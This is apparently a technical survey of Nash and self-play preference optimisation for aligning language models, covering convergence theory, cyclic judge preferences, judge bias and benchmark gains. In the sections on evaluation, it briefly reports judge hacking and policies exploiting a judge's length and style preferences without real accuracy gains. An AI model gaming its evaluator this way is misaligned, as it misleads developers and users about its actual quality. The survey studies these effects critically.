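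Researchers used to look for minimax winners by training two policies against each other, which is unstable and takes twice the memory. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that one policy playing against itself is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and update it by the same rule will always have identical policies. The paper's algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses the same win-rate rewards as DNO.

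The guarantee concerns the average of all the policies, and the proof is short. Regret is how much more the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have scored than the sequence of policies did. In self-play each policy faces itself and scores one half, so after T rounds

regret = max over π of [ P(π beats π₁) + … + P(π beats π_T) ] − T/2.

Dividing the sum by T gives the win rate of π over the average policy, which picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. Regret divided by T is therefore exactly half the average policy's duality gap. If a method's regret grows more slowly than T, its average policy approaches a Nash policy. In the cyclic example, the average of all eleven policies gives the responses probabilities of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39. Its duality gap is 0.13, compared with 0.71 for the last policy alone.

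For soft policy iteration with K possible responses and a well-chosen step size, the standard regret bound gives a gap of at most √(2 log K / T) after T rounds. With three possible responses, 220 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. If the possible responses are all 500-token sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same guarantee takes over a million rounds. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the error falls faster, as 1/T, when one option beats all the others by a clear margin.

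Using the average policy means storing every version of the model, or training another model to imitate the mixture. The practical variant of SPO instead returns the version that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. In one test, they combined three groups of raters, each with consistent preferences, whose majority preferences over three options were cyclic. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a method that kept retraining a reward model usually ended up with a single option. In another test, preferences over where a four-legged robot finished its walk were cyclic in direction. The robot's end points moved in full circles during training, so SPO matched the minimax winner on average, which is all the theorem guarantees. When the researchers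 flipped some labels at random, the reward model did better in some environments because it averaged out the noise.

A similarly named method, SPPO, brings the idea to language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out its steps. Like DNO, it samples several responses per prompt and estimates each one's win rate against the policy. The exact update would set log( π_new(y) / π_old(y) ) to s × (win rate) − log Z, where s is the step size, or 1/η in the earlier formula. SPPO replaces log Z with s/2 and fits the policy by least squares:

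loss = average of [ log( π(y) / π_old(y) ) − s × ( estimated win rate − 1/2 ) ]².

In the first round of the cyclic example, log Z is 1.019, so replacing it with 1 introduces little error. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced SPPO, states that the constant works only when it is close to the true value. The theory also assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the update and that the samples cover the possible inputs well.

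### Making the last round converge

A developer would rather deploy the last policy than a mixture of all of them. One way to make the last policy converge is to penalise both players for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the original model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines a player's payoff as its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from π_ref, plus β times its opponent's. This regularised game has exactly one Nash policy.

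Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a blend m of the current policy and the reference, then improves on the blend by soft policy iteration:

m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sβ) × π_ref(y)^(sβ),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) × exp( s × P(y beats m) ).

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". The pull toward the reference counteracts the outward spiral. Munos and colleagues measure distance by the KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy to the current one, and prove that in each round

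new distance ≤ (1 − sβ) × old distance + 2s².

With a fixed step, the distance shrinks to a floor of about 2s/β. With suitably shrinking steps, it is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. By this bound, 8,000 rounds are enough to reach a distance of 0.1 when β = 0.1, and 800,000 are enough when β = 0.01.

The regularised Nash policy can still lose badly in the original game. Its definition implies only that a response y beats it at most 1/2 + β log( 1 / π_ref(y) ) of the time. If β is 0.01 and the original model gives y with probability 10⁻⁴, this bound is 59%. If the probability is 10⁻²², the bound is above 100% and therefore vacuous. Long responses often have far smaller probabilities.

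Munos and colleagues trained policies against different opponents on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but beat a self-play policy only 21% of the time. The self-play policy beat the starting model 98% of the time, so the three models rank consistently, and training against the fixed opponent produced a weaker policy overall. The best opponents mixed a little of the starting model into the current policy. With a weight of 12.5% on the starting model, the trained policy beat the self-play policy 59% of the time.

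Nash-MD needs samples from the blend m, which a language model can't easily produce because the blend is defined over whole responses and the model writes one token at a time. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) keeps the pull toward the reference but compares pairs of responses from the current policy. Munos and colleagues note that this form of update also converges in the last round, but its speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model.

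Optimistic methods keep the original game and anticipate the opponent's next move. Optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) counts the most recent round's rewards twice, as a forecast of the next round's, which damps the spiral. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that after an initial phase, the last policy approaches a Nash policy of the original game at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

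Their theorem assumes a full-support equilibrium, a Nash policy that gives every possible response some probability. The cyclic example has one. But every response in a Nash policy's support must win exactly half the time against that policy, so with full support even gibberish would have to win half the time. The assumption also fails when one response beats all the others. It suits a short list of comparable answers better than everything a language model could write. The initial phase can also be long. The bound on its length grows with the square of the number of responses and the sixth power of one over the smallest equilibrium probability. For a uniform policy over 100 responses, these two factors alone multiply to 10¹⁶. Cai and colleagues report that OMWU's last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, so a bound on its convergence needs constants that depend on the particular game.

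The table compares the guarantees. A rate of 1/δ² means the number of rounds needed to reach a duality gap of δ is proportional to 1/δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. The rates for SPPO and OMWU are the ones Chen and colleagues list.

| Method | Which policy converges | To what | Rounds needed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Average | Nash policy | 1/δ² (1/δ with a clear winner) | An update with slowly growing regret |
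| SPPO | Average | Nash policy | 1/δ² | Flexible model, good coverage |
| Nash-MD | Last | Regularised Nash policy | 8/(β²ε) for a KL divergence of ε | Exact win rates, a separate probability for each response |
| INPO | Last | Regularised Nash policy | Depends on the rarest response under π_ref | Exact updates, suitable step sizes |
| OMWU | Last | Nash policy | log(1/δ) after an initial phase | Exact win rates, full-support equilibrium |

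Other methods fall in between. ONPO, from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), needs about 1/δ rounds, but its guarantee again covers only the average policy. According to Chen and colleagues, EGPO achieves the same rate for the last policy.

### What sets the number of queries

Those rates are in rounds, and most of them assume exact win rates. A real oracle gives one random win or loss per query, and it takes about 100 queries to estimate a single response's win rate with a standard error of 0.05. In the worst case, this noise also makes the gap shrink at a slower rate. Cai and colleagues construct a method whose last policy has a gap of order log d / T when each player learns the exact win rates of all its d responses. When each player sees only the result of the response it played, the gap falls as T^(−1/5). Cutting the gap to a tenth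 then takes 100,000 times as many rounds, instead of ten times as many. Their players don't share information, but a developer controls both sides and can choose which pairs to compare.

That choice matters because the data must cover the responses that would beat the policy. On-policy sampling can miss them, as it does in the case Nan and colleagues used to show that plain INPO can need exp(1/(4β)) samples. A small β makes the problem worse because it lets the Nash policy put most of its weight on responses that the original model almost never gives.

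Their remedy, an algorithm called ENPO, also samples from a second, "explorer" policy. In each round it pairs responses from an earlier policy with responses from the explorer and estimates how often each beats the current policy. It then fits the next policy to these estimates, with an extra term that keeps it close to its own recent samples. Finally, it picks a new explorer to find responses on which some alternative policy could still disagree most with the new one, given the data so far.

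Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret, defined here as the sum of the duality gaps over all rounds, grows roughly as √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. The average gap per round therefore falls as 1/√T, and reaching an average gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Round t needs a batch of order t³, or about a million samples in round 100, so the total is on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples. Nan and colleagues say they didn't try to reduce the batch size. A second version, BENPO, reduces the regret to log T / β, but it must solve for a Nash policy of an estimated game in every round, which nobody can do exactly for a language model.

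Another way to save queries is to assume that preferences have a simple structure. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a list of d numbers, φ(y), and assume that

P(y beats y') = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y') ),

where Θ is an unknown table of d × d numbers that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, this formula can represent cycles. Place three responses at equal distances around a circle, and let Θ compare the angles between them, so that each response beats the next one round.

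Their main result is that the duality gap is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimate of Θ. Halving the error quarters the gap. The square comes from regularisation, because without a penalty the bound only falls in proportion to the error. It holds for a broad class of penalties, not just KL divergence. A simple strategy then suffices, in which one player uses the Nash policy for the current estimate while the other samples from an exploration policy. Its regret is at most of order

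d⁴ (log T)² / (β × C_min),

where C_min measures how well the exploration policy's responses cover the direction in feature space that they cover worst. C_min can't exceed 1/d, so the bound contains a factor of at least d⁵. With 1,000 features that is 10¹⁵. The paper compares this with an earlier analysis that needs no coverage assumption but has a factor of exp(9/β) instead. If preferences depend on only a few combinations of features, a different strategy removes the explicit powers of d from the bound. It explores first, then commits to one policy. Its dependence on coverage is worse, at 1/C_min² or 1/C_min^(4/3), depending on how long it explores.

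A larger penalty for drift (a larger β) makes the Nash policy easier to find and reduces the number of queries, but it also keeps that policy closer to the original model, where it may be easier to beat.

### Assumptions that fail for a language model

Nan and colleagues assume that training chooses from a finite set of policies, and their bound grows with the logarithm of the size of that set. Networks with 8 billion 16-bit parameters form a finite set, but the logarithm of its size is about 89 billion. Real training needs far less data than such a bound implies because networks generalise in ways the bound doesn't capture. Nash-MD and OMWU, as analysed, store a separate probability for every response, whereas in a network, changing the probability of one response affects others.

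The same proofs rely on realisability, which means that the network can represent the exact next policy. Nan and colleagues assume this for every policy in the set that isn't already close to the Nash policy. Even when the network can represent the next policy, training may not find it, as Zhang and Ranganath's single-round experiments showed.

The oracle must also be exact, or at least unbiased, so that its random errors cancel out over many queries. If a language model judge favours long answers, more queries won't average out that bias, and the policy will learn the judge's preferences instead of people's, as it would in a single round.

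Nobody trains for close to the number of rounds that the convergence theorems require; Nan and colleagues ran three. With so few rounds, a convergence theorem is mainly a reason to prefer one update rule to another, and evidence that a rule works has to come from experiments.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by not training. It draws N responses to a prompt from the original model, has the judge compare them, and solves the small game among them by self-play. The set of responses really is finite, and each has its own probability. But the method can only produce responses in the sample, and its bound on the duality gap still contains a coverage coefficient.

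### Is the Nash policy the right goal?

A win rate measures how often one response is preferred to another, but not how strongly. Suppose the oracle prefers A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% and B to C 99%. The Nash policy always outputs A. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would rank B first, because B wins 74% of its comparisons and A only 51%. If the 51% of people who prefer A to B barely care and the other 49% care a great deal, B looks like the better answer.

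*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how general this insensitivity to the size of the majority is. It replaces the game's usual payoff, the win probability, with a function of that probability. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers in each pairwise comparison with another response. If one exists, the Nash policy always selects it, however small its majorities, exactly when win probabilities below one half give a lower payoff than a tie and those above one half give a payoff at least as high as a tie.

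Shi and colleagues present this as a strength, because a judge can get every probability wrong and still lead to the right winner if it gets the majority right in each pair. A second reply to the objection follows from an argument by Munos and colleagues that reward models depend on the responses in their training data. Without C, the reward model in the example would also rank A above B. It ranks B higher only because the data includes C, which B beats by a wide margin. The Nash policy is A with or without C. Comparisons also don't record how much anyone cares. Bradley-Terry infers strength from how often a response wins, so a unanimous but mild preference looks the same as a unanimous and passionate one. The objection therefore applies to pairwise comparison in general, though the Nash policy discards more of the information than a reward model does.

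The equilibrium may also randomise, so the same question gets different answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring ties, this happens exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. At least three responses then have positive probability. They also prove that a set of scores can match the majority's choice in every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, meaning a loop in which each response beats the next by majority and the last beats the first.

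Raters who are each consistent can together produce a preference cycle. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When three raters rank three responses at random, this happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues show that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others by majority vote, falls toward zero, roughly as 1/√n for three raters and n responses.

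These results rest on a model in which raters form their rankings independently and at random, choosing each next response with probability proportional to a fixed weight. The weights can differ only within limits, which rule out the strong agreement found on factual questions, where most raters prefer correct answers to wrong ones. Even if there is a cycle somewhere among thousands of responses, it may involve only bad ones, which wouldn't affect the Nash policy. The theorem about Condorcet winners is therefore more relevant than the one about cycles, and it is most convincing for matters of taste or opinion.

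When preferences form a cycle, randomising may be what people want. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences cycle over three answers. If one group makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the Nash policy gives two answers with probability 35% each and the third with probability 30%. A policy fully optimised against a reward model fitted to the same people would give a single answer. A tiny shift in the size of the groups could change which answer that is, but it would change the Nash probabilities only slightly.

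But the Nash policy doesn't always represent minorities. If 60% prefer A to B and these are the only two answers, it always gives A. One might instead want answers to appear in proportion to their support, which Shi and colleagues call preference matching. They prove that no smooth payoff function of the pairwise probabilities can guarantee this, even if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. If there are no ties, Nash training does guarantee that the policy randomises only within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat everything outside the group.

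### How often a judge's preferences are cyclic

This problem arises only if real judges have cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare answers to the AlpacaEval instructions from three models at a time, judging each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from a judge that flipped a coin for each pair.

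Later measurements still find cycles in newer judges' preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that cycles are common and get worse with weaker judges.

Even if cycles are rare in groups of three responses, they can be common in larger sets. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, and if each group had an independent 5% chance of a cycle, almost every prompt would have at least one. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested this on 100 prompts, using increasing numbers of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. With enough responses, the judge's preferences often contained a cycle, and often no response beat all the others. Having the judge assess each checklist item separately reduced both problems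 but did not eliminate either.

Cycles almost disappear when whole models are compared. Xu and colleagues averaged the judgements over all instructions and found no cycles among 20 models after correcting for the order of the responses. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, one averaged policy beat a conventional RLHF policy, which beat the self-play policy, which beat the averaged one, but all three margins were about one percentage point and could easily be noise. This suggests that a developer who compares successive versions by their overall win rates will seldom see a cycle. However, training changes probabilities separately for each prompt, and cycles do occur on individual prompts.

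How much those cycles matter depends on their cause. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are very common among nearly equal options, as social choice theorists have long known. If a judge has no real preference among three good answers, its choices will sometimes form a cycle by chance, and a policy that moves among those answers loses little. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that a model may hold several coherent rankings and apply different ones on different occasions, so its pooled answers look incoherent, as the three raters' majority votes do. More queries would not remove those cycles, and a single score per response would misrepresent them.

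Small preference margins also limit how large the gap can get. In the ten-round example, each response always beat the next, which allowed the gap to reach 0.71. If each beat the next only 55% of the time, no policy over the three responses could have a gap above 0.1.

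## What have models gained from a stronger oracle?

Rosset and colleagues tested DNO in 2024 on Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral-7B. They split the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, across three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, graded the responses and supplied the teacher's answers.

On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7.0% to 25.0%. A larger run, with about ten times as many prompts spread over six rounds, reached 34.4%. The judge tends to pick longer answers, so AlpacaEval also publishes a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. By that measure, the model rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, and to 33.1% in the larger run.

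### Which comparisons helped

Rosset and colleagues also trained the same starting model in several other ways on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% | 10.8% | 1,174 |
| Imitating preferred answers, all from GPT-4-Turbo | 8.0% | 11.6% | 1,420 |
| SPIN: the teacher wins every pair | 16.1% | 16.2% | 1,922 |
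| DPO on UltraFeedback's fixed pairs | 18.2% | 19.5% | 1,884 |
| DNO with only the pairs the teacher won | 19.2% | 21.6% | 1,795 |
| Full DNO | 25.0% | 22.6% | 2,228 |

SPIN is an earlier method that needs no judge because it treats the teacher's answer as the winner of every pair. The SPIN figures come from Rosset and colleagues' re-run of the method. SPIN's assumption becomes less accurate as the policy improves. By the last round, SPIN would produce about 100,000 teacher wins, whereas the judge in the corresponding DNO run found only 9,900 pairs in which the teacher won by a wide margin.

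Training only on pairs that the teacher had actually won raised the win rate to 19.2%, and adding pairs won by the student's own responses raised it to 25.0%. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the student has to learn from its wins over the teacher. The length-controlled win rate supports this only weakly, since it rose by one point when the student's wins were added and by more than five when the judge's labels replaced SPIN's automatic ones.

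Training in rounds also mattered. Training the starting model on the pooled and shuffled pairs from all three rounds gave a win rate of only 18.3%. Most of the pairs in that run no longer came from the policy being trained.

### Did the student surpass its teacher?

In the last round, one of the student's responses beat GPT-4-Turbo's in 32,400 of the 50,400 new training pairs (64%). This percentage differs from a win rate because the margin rule was less strict for the student's wins than for the teacher's, and a single prompt could contribute up to five student wins. On average, 1.9 of the student's five responses beat the teacher's. The best of the five did so on only 43.6% of prompts, although some of the rest were presumably ties.

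The average grades favour the student more clearly. GPT-4-Turbo gave the student's responses 5.25 out of 6 and its own 4.59. On AlpacaEval, however, GPT-4-Turbo preferred its own answers to the finished student's three times out of four. The prompts and the form of judging both differed, so whether the student surpasses the teacher depends on how the two are compared. Neither result shows that people preferred the student's answers or that they were more often correct.

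The teacher's average grade fell from 4.99 in the first round to 4.59 in the third, which is odd because GPT-4-Turbo had written all its answers in advance. The different prompts used in each round can't fully explain the drop, because in the variant restricted to teacher wins, the teacher still averaged 4.87 in the third round. The judge graded all six responses side by side, so the teacher's answers may have looked worse next to stronger responses. Rosset and colleagues say they don't know whether the drop is harmless or a sign of a deeper problem.

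### Scores that did not follow the win rate

The average length of the model's sampled responses jumped from 162 words to 671 after one round of training, then fell to 361 after the next. Rosset and colleagues think the jump wasted computation on a spurious signal, and say they wish they could have controlled it better.

Results on tests with answer keys were mixed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell in every round, from 63.5% to 57.2%, 56.2% and then 54.2%. SPIN scored lower still, at 44.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, and scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 60.9% to 67.2%. The average over six such tests rose by two points, so it does not show the loss in mathematics.

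The MT-Bench results are another reason for doubt. On this benchmark, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The score rose from 6.88 to 7.48 in the smaller run, but ended at 6.97 in the larger one. The larger run's win rate on AlpacaEval peaked at 35.0% after the fifth round, when its MT-Bench score was 6.75, lower than before training. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. That is a fair reason to ignore small changes in the MT-Bench score, but it doesn't explain why the score barely changed while the win rate rose fivefold.

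Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a similar disconnect across many models. The preferences of language model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and the judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. A jump from 7% to 34% is therefore not a reliable measure of general ability. The 7B model's length-controlled win rate was higher than the 30.2% scored by GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from the previous year.

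### One model in four roles

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, graded the training responses, wrote the opposing answers on AlpacaEval and judged the comparisons. Under the single-round guarantee, training against an oracle should raise the win rate under that oracle. Optimisation can fail in practice, but the AlpacaEval result confirms that the win rate rose, even on prompts outside the training set. The result doesn't show whether the answers improved or merely suit GPT-4-Turbo's preferences better.

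AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking of models has a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers. This is the usual defence of AlpacaEval, but the correlation was measured across many models and need not hold for one trained on the judge's own grades. Such a model could learn to raise its grades without giving answers that people prefer.

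Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own output. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then compared two of these students at a time, with each student's teacher acting as a judge. For each student, they calculated

( win rate under its own teacher − average win rate under the two judges ) / average win rate under the two judges,

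and averaged the result over both students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate over the other, the average for each student is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which is equivalent to each teacher giving its own student about 62%. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B. The near-zero score does not rule out a shared bias, because the score detects only differences between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same features, that bias cancels out.

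Li and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and judge for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher; the student imitates its answers | 23.6% |
| The teacher was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| The judge is a close relative of the teacher | 8.9% |
| The judge is an older relative of the teacher | 2.8% |
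| The judge labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to DNO and suggests a modest bias, equivalent to about 53% against 47%. But DNO had more opportunity for leakage, because it used the judge for up to six rounds and the judge itself wrote many of the preferred responses.

The bias seems to come mainly from surface features. The judges did little better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics.

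Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. The Opus model had the best answers overall and still ranked its own about one place too high (0.97). Two Qwen models had the weakest answers and ranked them low, but not as low as the others did, so answer quality alone doesn't explain the effect. The size of the bias depends heavily on the measure. Terra, a GPT model, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors', yet had the most negative bias of any judge when the comparison used scores instead of ranks.

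Models may appear to favour their own answers partly because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that raw differences can mix bias with real quality, and reviews attempts to separate them, for instance by using tasks with checkable answers. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), earlier work found that models better at recognising their own output also favour it more. Recognition can't fully explain the preference, because Li and colleagues' judges were poor at recognising the student models they favoured.

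Leakage would inflate DNO's headline figure, the student's win rate on AlpacaEval, while self-preference would lower it because the judge also generated the opposing answers. Nobody has measured both biases for DNO's models, so the direction of the net error is unknown.

### Would imitation have done as well?

A stronger model can write answers as well as judge them, so a developer could train on its answers instead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that most of RLAIF's apparent gains in open models at the time came from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the initial training answers. Developers typically trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, so GPT-4 had no influence until the second stage, where the impressive gains appeared.

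To separate the two effects, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models in different ways on the same prompts. One version imitated GPT-3.5's answers on a tenth of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest through DPO. It usually scored more than ten points higher than a version that only imitated GPT-3.5. But a version that only imitated GPT-4's answers matched or beat the preference-trained version for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

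They attribute this to coverage. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, a teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher raised the student to roughly the teacher's level. Training on preferences between the student's own samples improved it but left it well below the teacher, because the samples contained hardly any responses as good as the teacher's. The simulation also implies that preference training could take a student past its teacher once the student's samples include better responses than the teacher's.

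Sharma and colleagues used the same model to label preferences and to evaluate the results. They reasoned that this favoured RLAIF, which would make its failure to win more striking. But Li and colleagues later measured a leakage score of 23.6% for imitation and only 5.2% for DPO, so a GPT-4 judge may instead have given an undeserved advantage to the models that imitated GPT-4.

DNO's imitation baseline is the closest thing to a direct test, and its result is very different. Four passes of training on GPT-4-Turbo's answers raised Orca-2.5's win rate from 7.0% to 8.0%, while DPO on fixed pairs raised it to 18.2%. Length explains only part of the difference, since the length-controlled figures are 11.6% and 19.5%. The starting models may explain some of the conflict. Orca-2.5 had already been instruction-tuned, and Sharma and colleagues found that imitation soon stops helping, with a tenth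 of their prompts giving nearly all the benefit of the full set. A raw base model could gain a lot from imitation that Orca-2.5 had already gained.

That still doesn't explain why training on preferences added so little after imitation of GPT-4 in one study and so much in the other. Sharma and colleagues labelled a single batch, with one teacher answer and one student answer per prompt. Rosset and colleagues compared more responses per prompt and kept only pairs with wide margins, and full DNO sampled new responses in every round. The evaluations also differed. Sharma and colleagues compared every model with text-davinci-003, a much weaker opponent, which may have made strong models harder to tell apart. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

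Sharma and colleagues say AI feedback may be promising if the samples include good enough responses and the labels are accurate, and they don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, whereas a strong language model can write a full answer with less computation than it takes to read and compare two.

### Oracles that cannot write answers

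*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* used PairRM as its oracle, a model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preference data. PairRM reads two responses and outputs a preference, but it can't write responses, so the policies it trained couldn't learn by imitating it. It is far smaller than those policies, and is stronger only in that it carries information about human choices that they may lack.

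Over three rounds of SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, then 26.9%, then 28.5%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses from the untrained Mistral model gave 22.5%, so training raised the win rate more than selection alone. These results counter the strongest version of the imitation argument, because the models learned only from their own responses and PairRM's comparisons of them.

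PairRM labelled the training data, but GPT-4-Turbo judged the final test. Using a separate evaluator was most clearly useful for IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared-error loss. PairRM ranked each new IPO model above the one before, and the last one above SPPO's. Under GPT-4-Turbo, IPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% after the first round to 21.1% and then 20.1%, while its answers grew from 1,693 characters to 2,760. A developer who relied on PairRM alone would therefore have chosen the wrong model. The paper attributes the disagreement between the evaluators to PairRM's bias toward long answers.

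*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports a larger gain with a different oracle, an 8-billion-parameter model that compares pairs of responses. Three rounds of INPO raised an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B from 16.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval, and from 10.2% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. With a Bradley-Terry reward model as the oracle, INPO reached only 37.6% on AlpacaEval, but the two oracles also differed in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping Bradley-Terry.

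| Method and starting model | Oracle | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.8% → 22.6% | 63.5% → 54.2% |
| SPIN re-run, Orca-2.5 (7B) | None; the teacher always wins | 10.8% → 16.2% | 63.5% → 44.8% |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | 17.1% → 28.5% | 41.9% → 42.7% |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4B) | 22.9% → 38.8% | 75.9% → 74.9% |
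| INPO, instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B | Pair-reading model (8B) | 16.0% → 42.6% | 73.4% → 80.8% |

The table doesn't show which method is best, because the starting models, oracles and amounts of data all differ. When INPO's developers ran SPPO with INPO's starting model and oracle, it reached 32.8%, about ten points behind INPO. This comparison is fairer, though INPO's own developers ran it.

Even small changes to the evaluator can affect a model's score more than a change of method does. *S-SPPO* (2026) presents a modified SPPO that scored 40.95% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 38.77% for the original. The same S-SPPO model scored 47.46% when a GPT-4 Turbo annotator judged it, an increase about three times as large as the one from changing the method.

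### Gains that a key, a program or a person can confirm

The GSM8K column shows that training on preferences can raise, lower or leave unchanged a model's accuracy in math. The training loss may partly explain these differences. In the SPPO experiments, iterative DPO with the same oracle and prompts lowered Mistral's accuracy from 41.9% to 32.3%, while SPPO kept it roughly constant. Yet in the INPO experiments, iterative DPO did slightly better than INPO, at 81.3%. The INPO paper suggests that training helped the model use knowledge it already had. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 30.2% to 28.9%, which fits that suggestion because a judge that only picks between answers can't easily supply missing facts.

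Studies from 2025 and 2026 more often use rubrics, and some check the results against an answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that policies trained on a judge's rubric scores also improved on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The judge wasn't the only source of information, because stronger models had written the rubrics with access to reference answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), by contrast, one judge's acceptance rate for answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy.

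Programs can check some instructions exactly, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained four models of up to 30 billion parameters with a reward from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which judged each response both against a rubric and as a whole. All four improved on two tests of such instructions, by 2 to 12 points on IFEval and 3 to 8 on IFBench. When a prompt contained such instructions, the reward also included the result of a program that checked them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the programs, which make fewer mistakes than a judge.

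Without an answer key or a checking program, researchers can at least use a judge that had no part in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two such judges from different model families and gave them a reference answer but not the training rubric. Both judges ranked every rubric-trained system above those trained only on a reward for retrieving documents.

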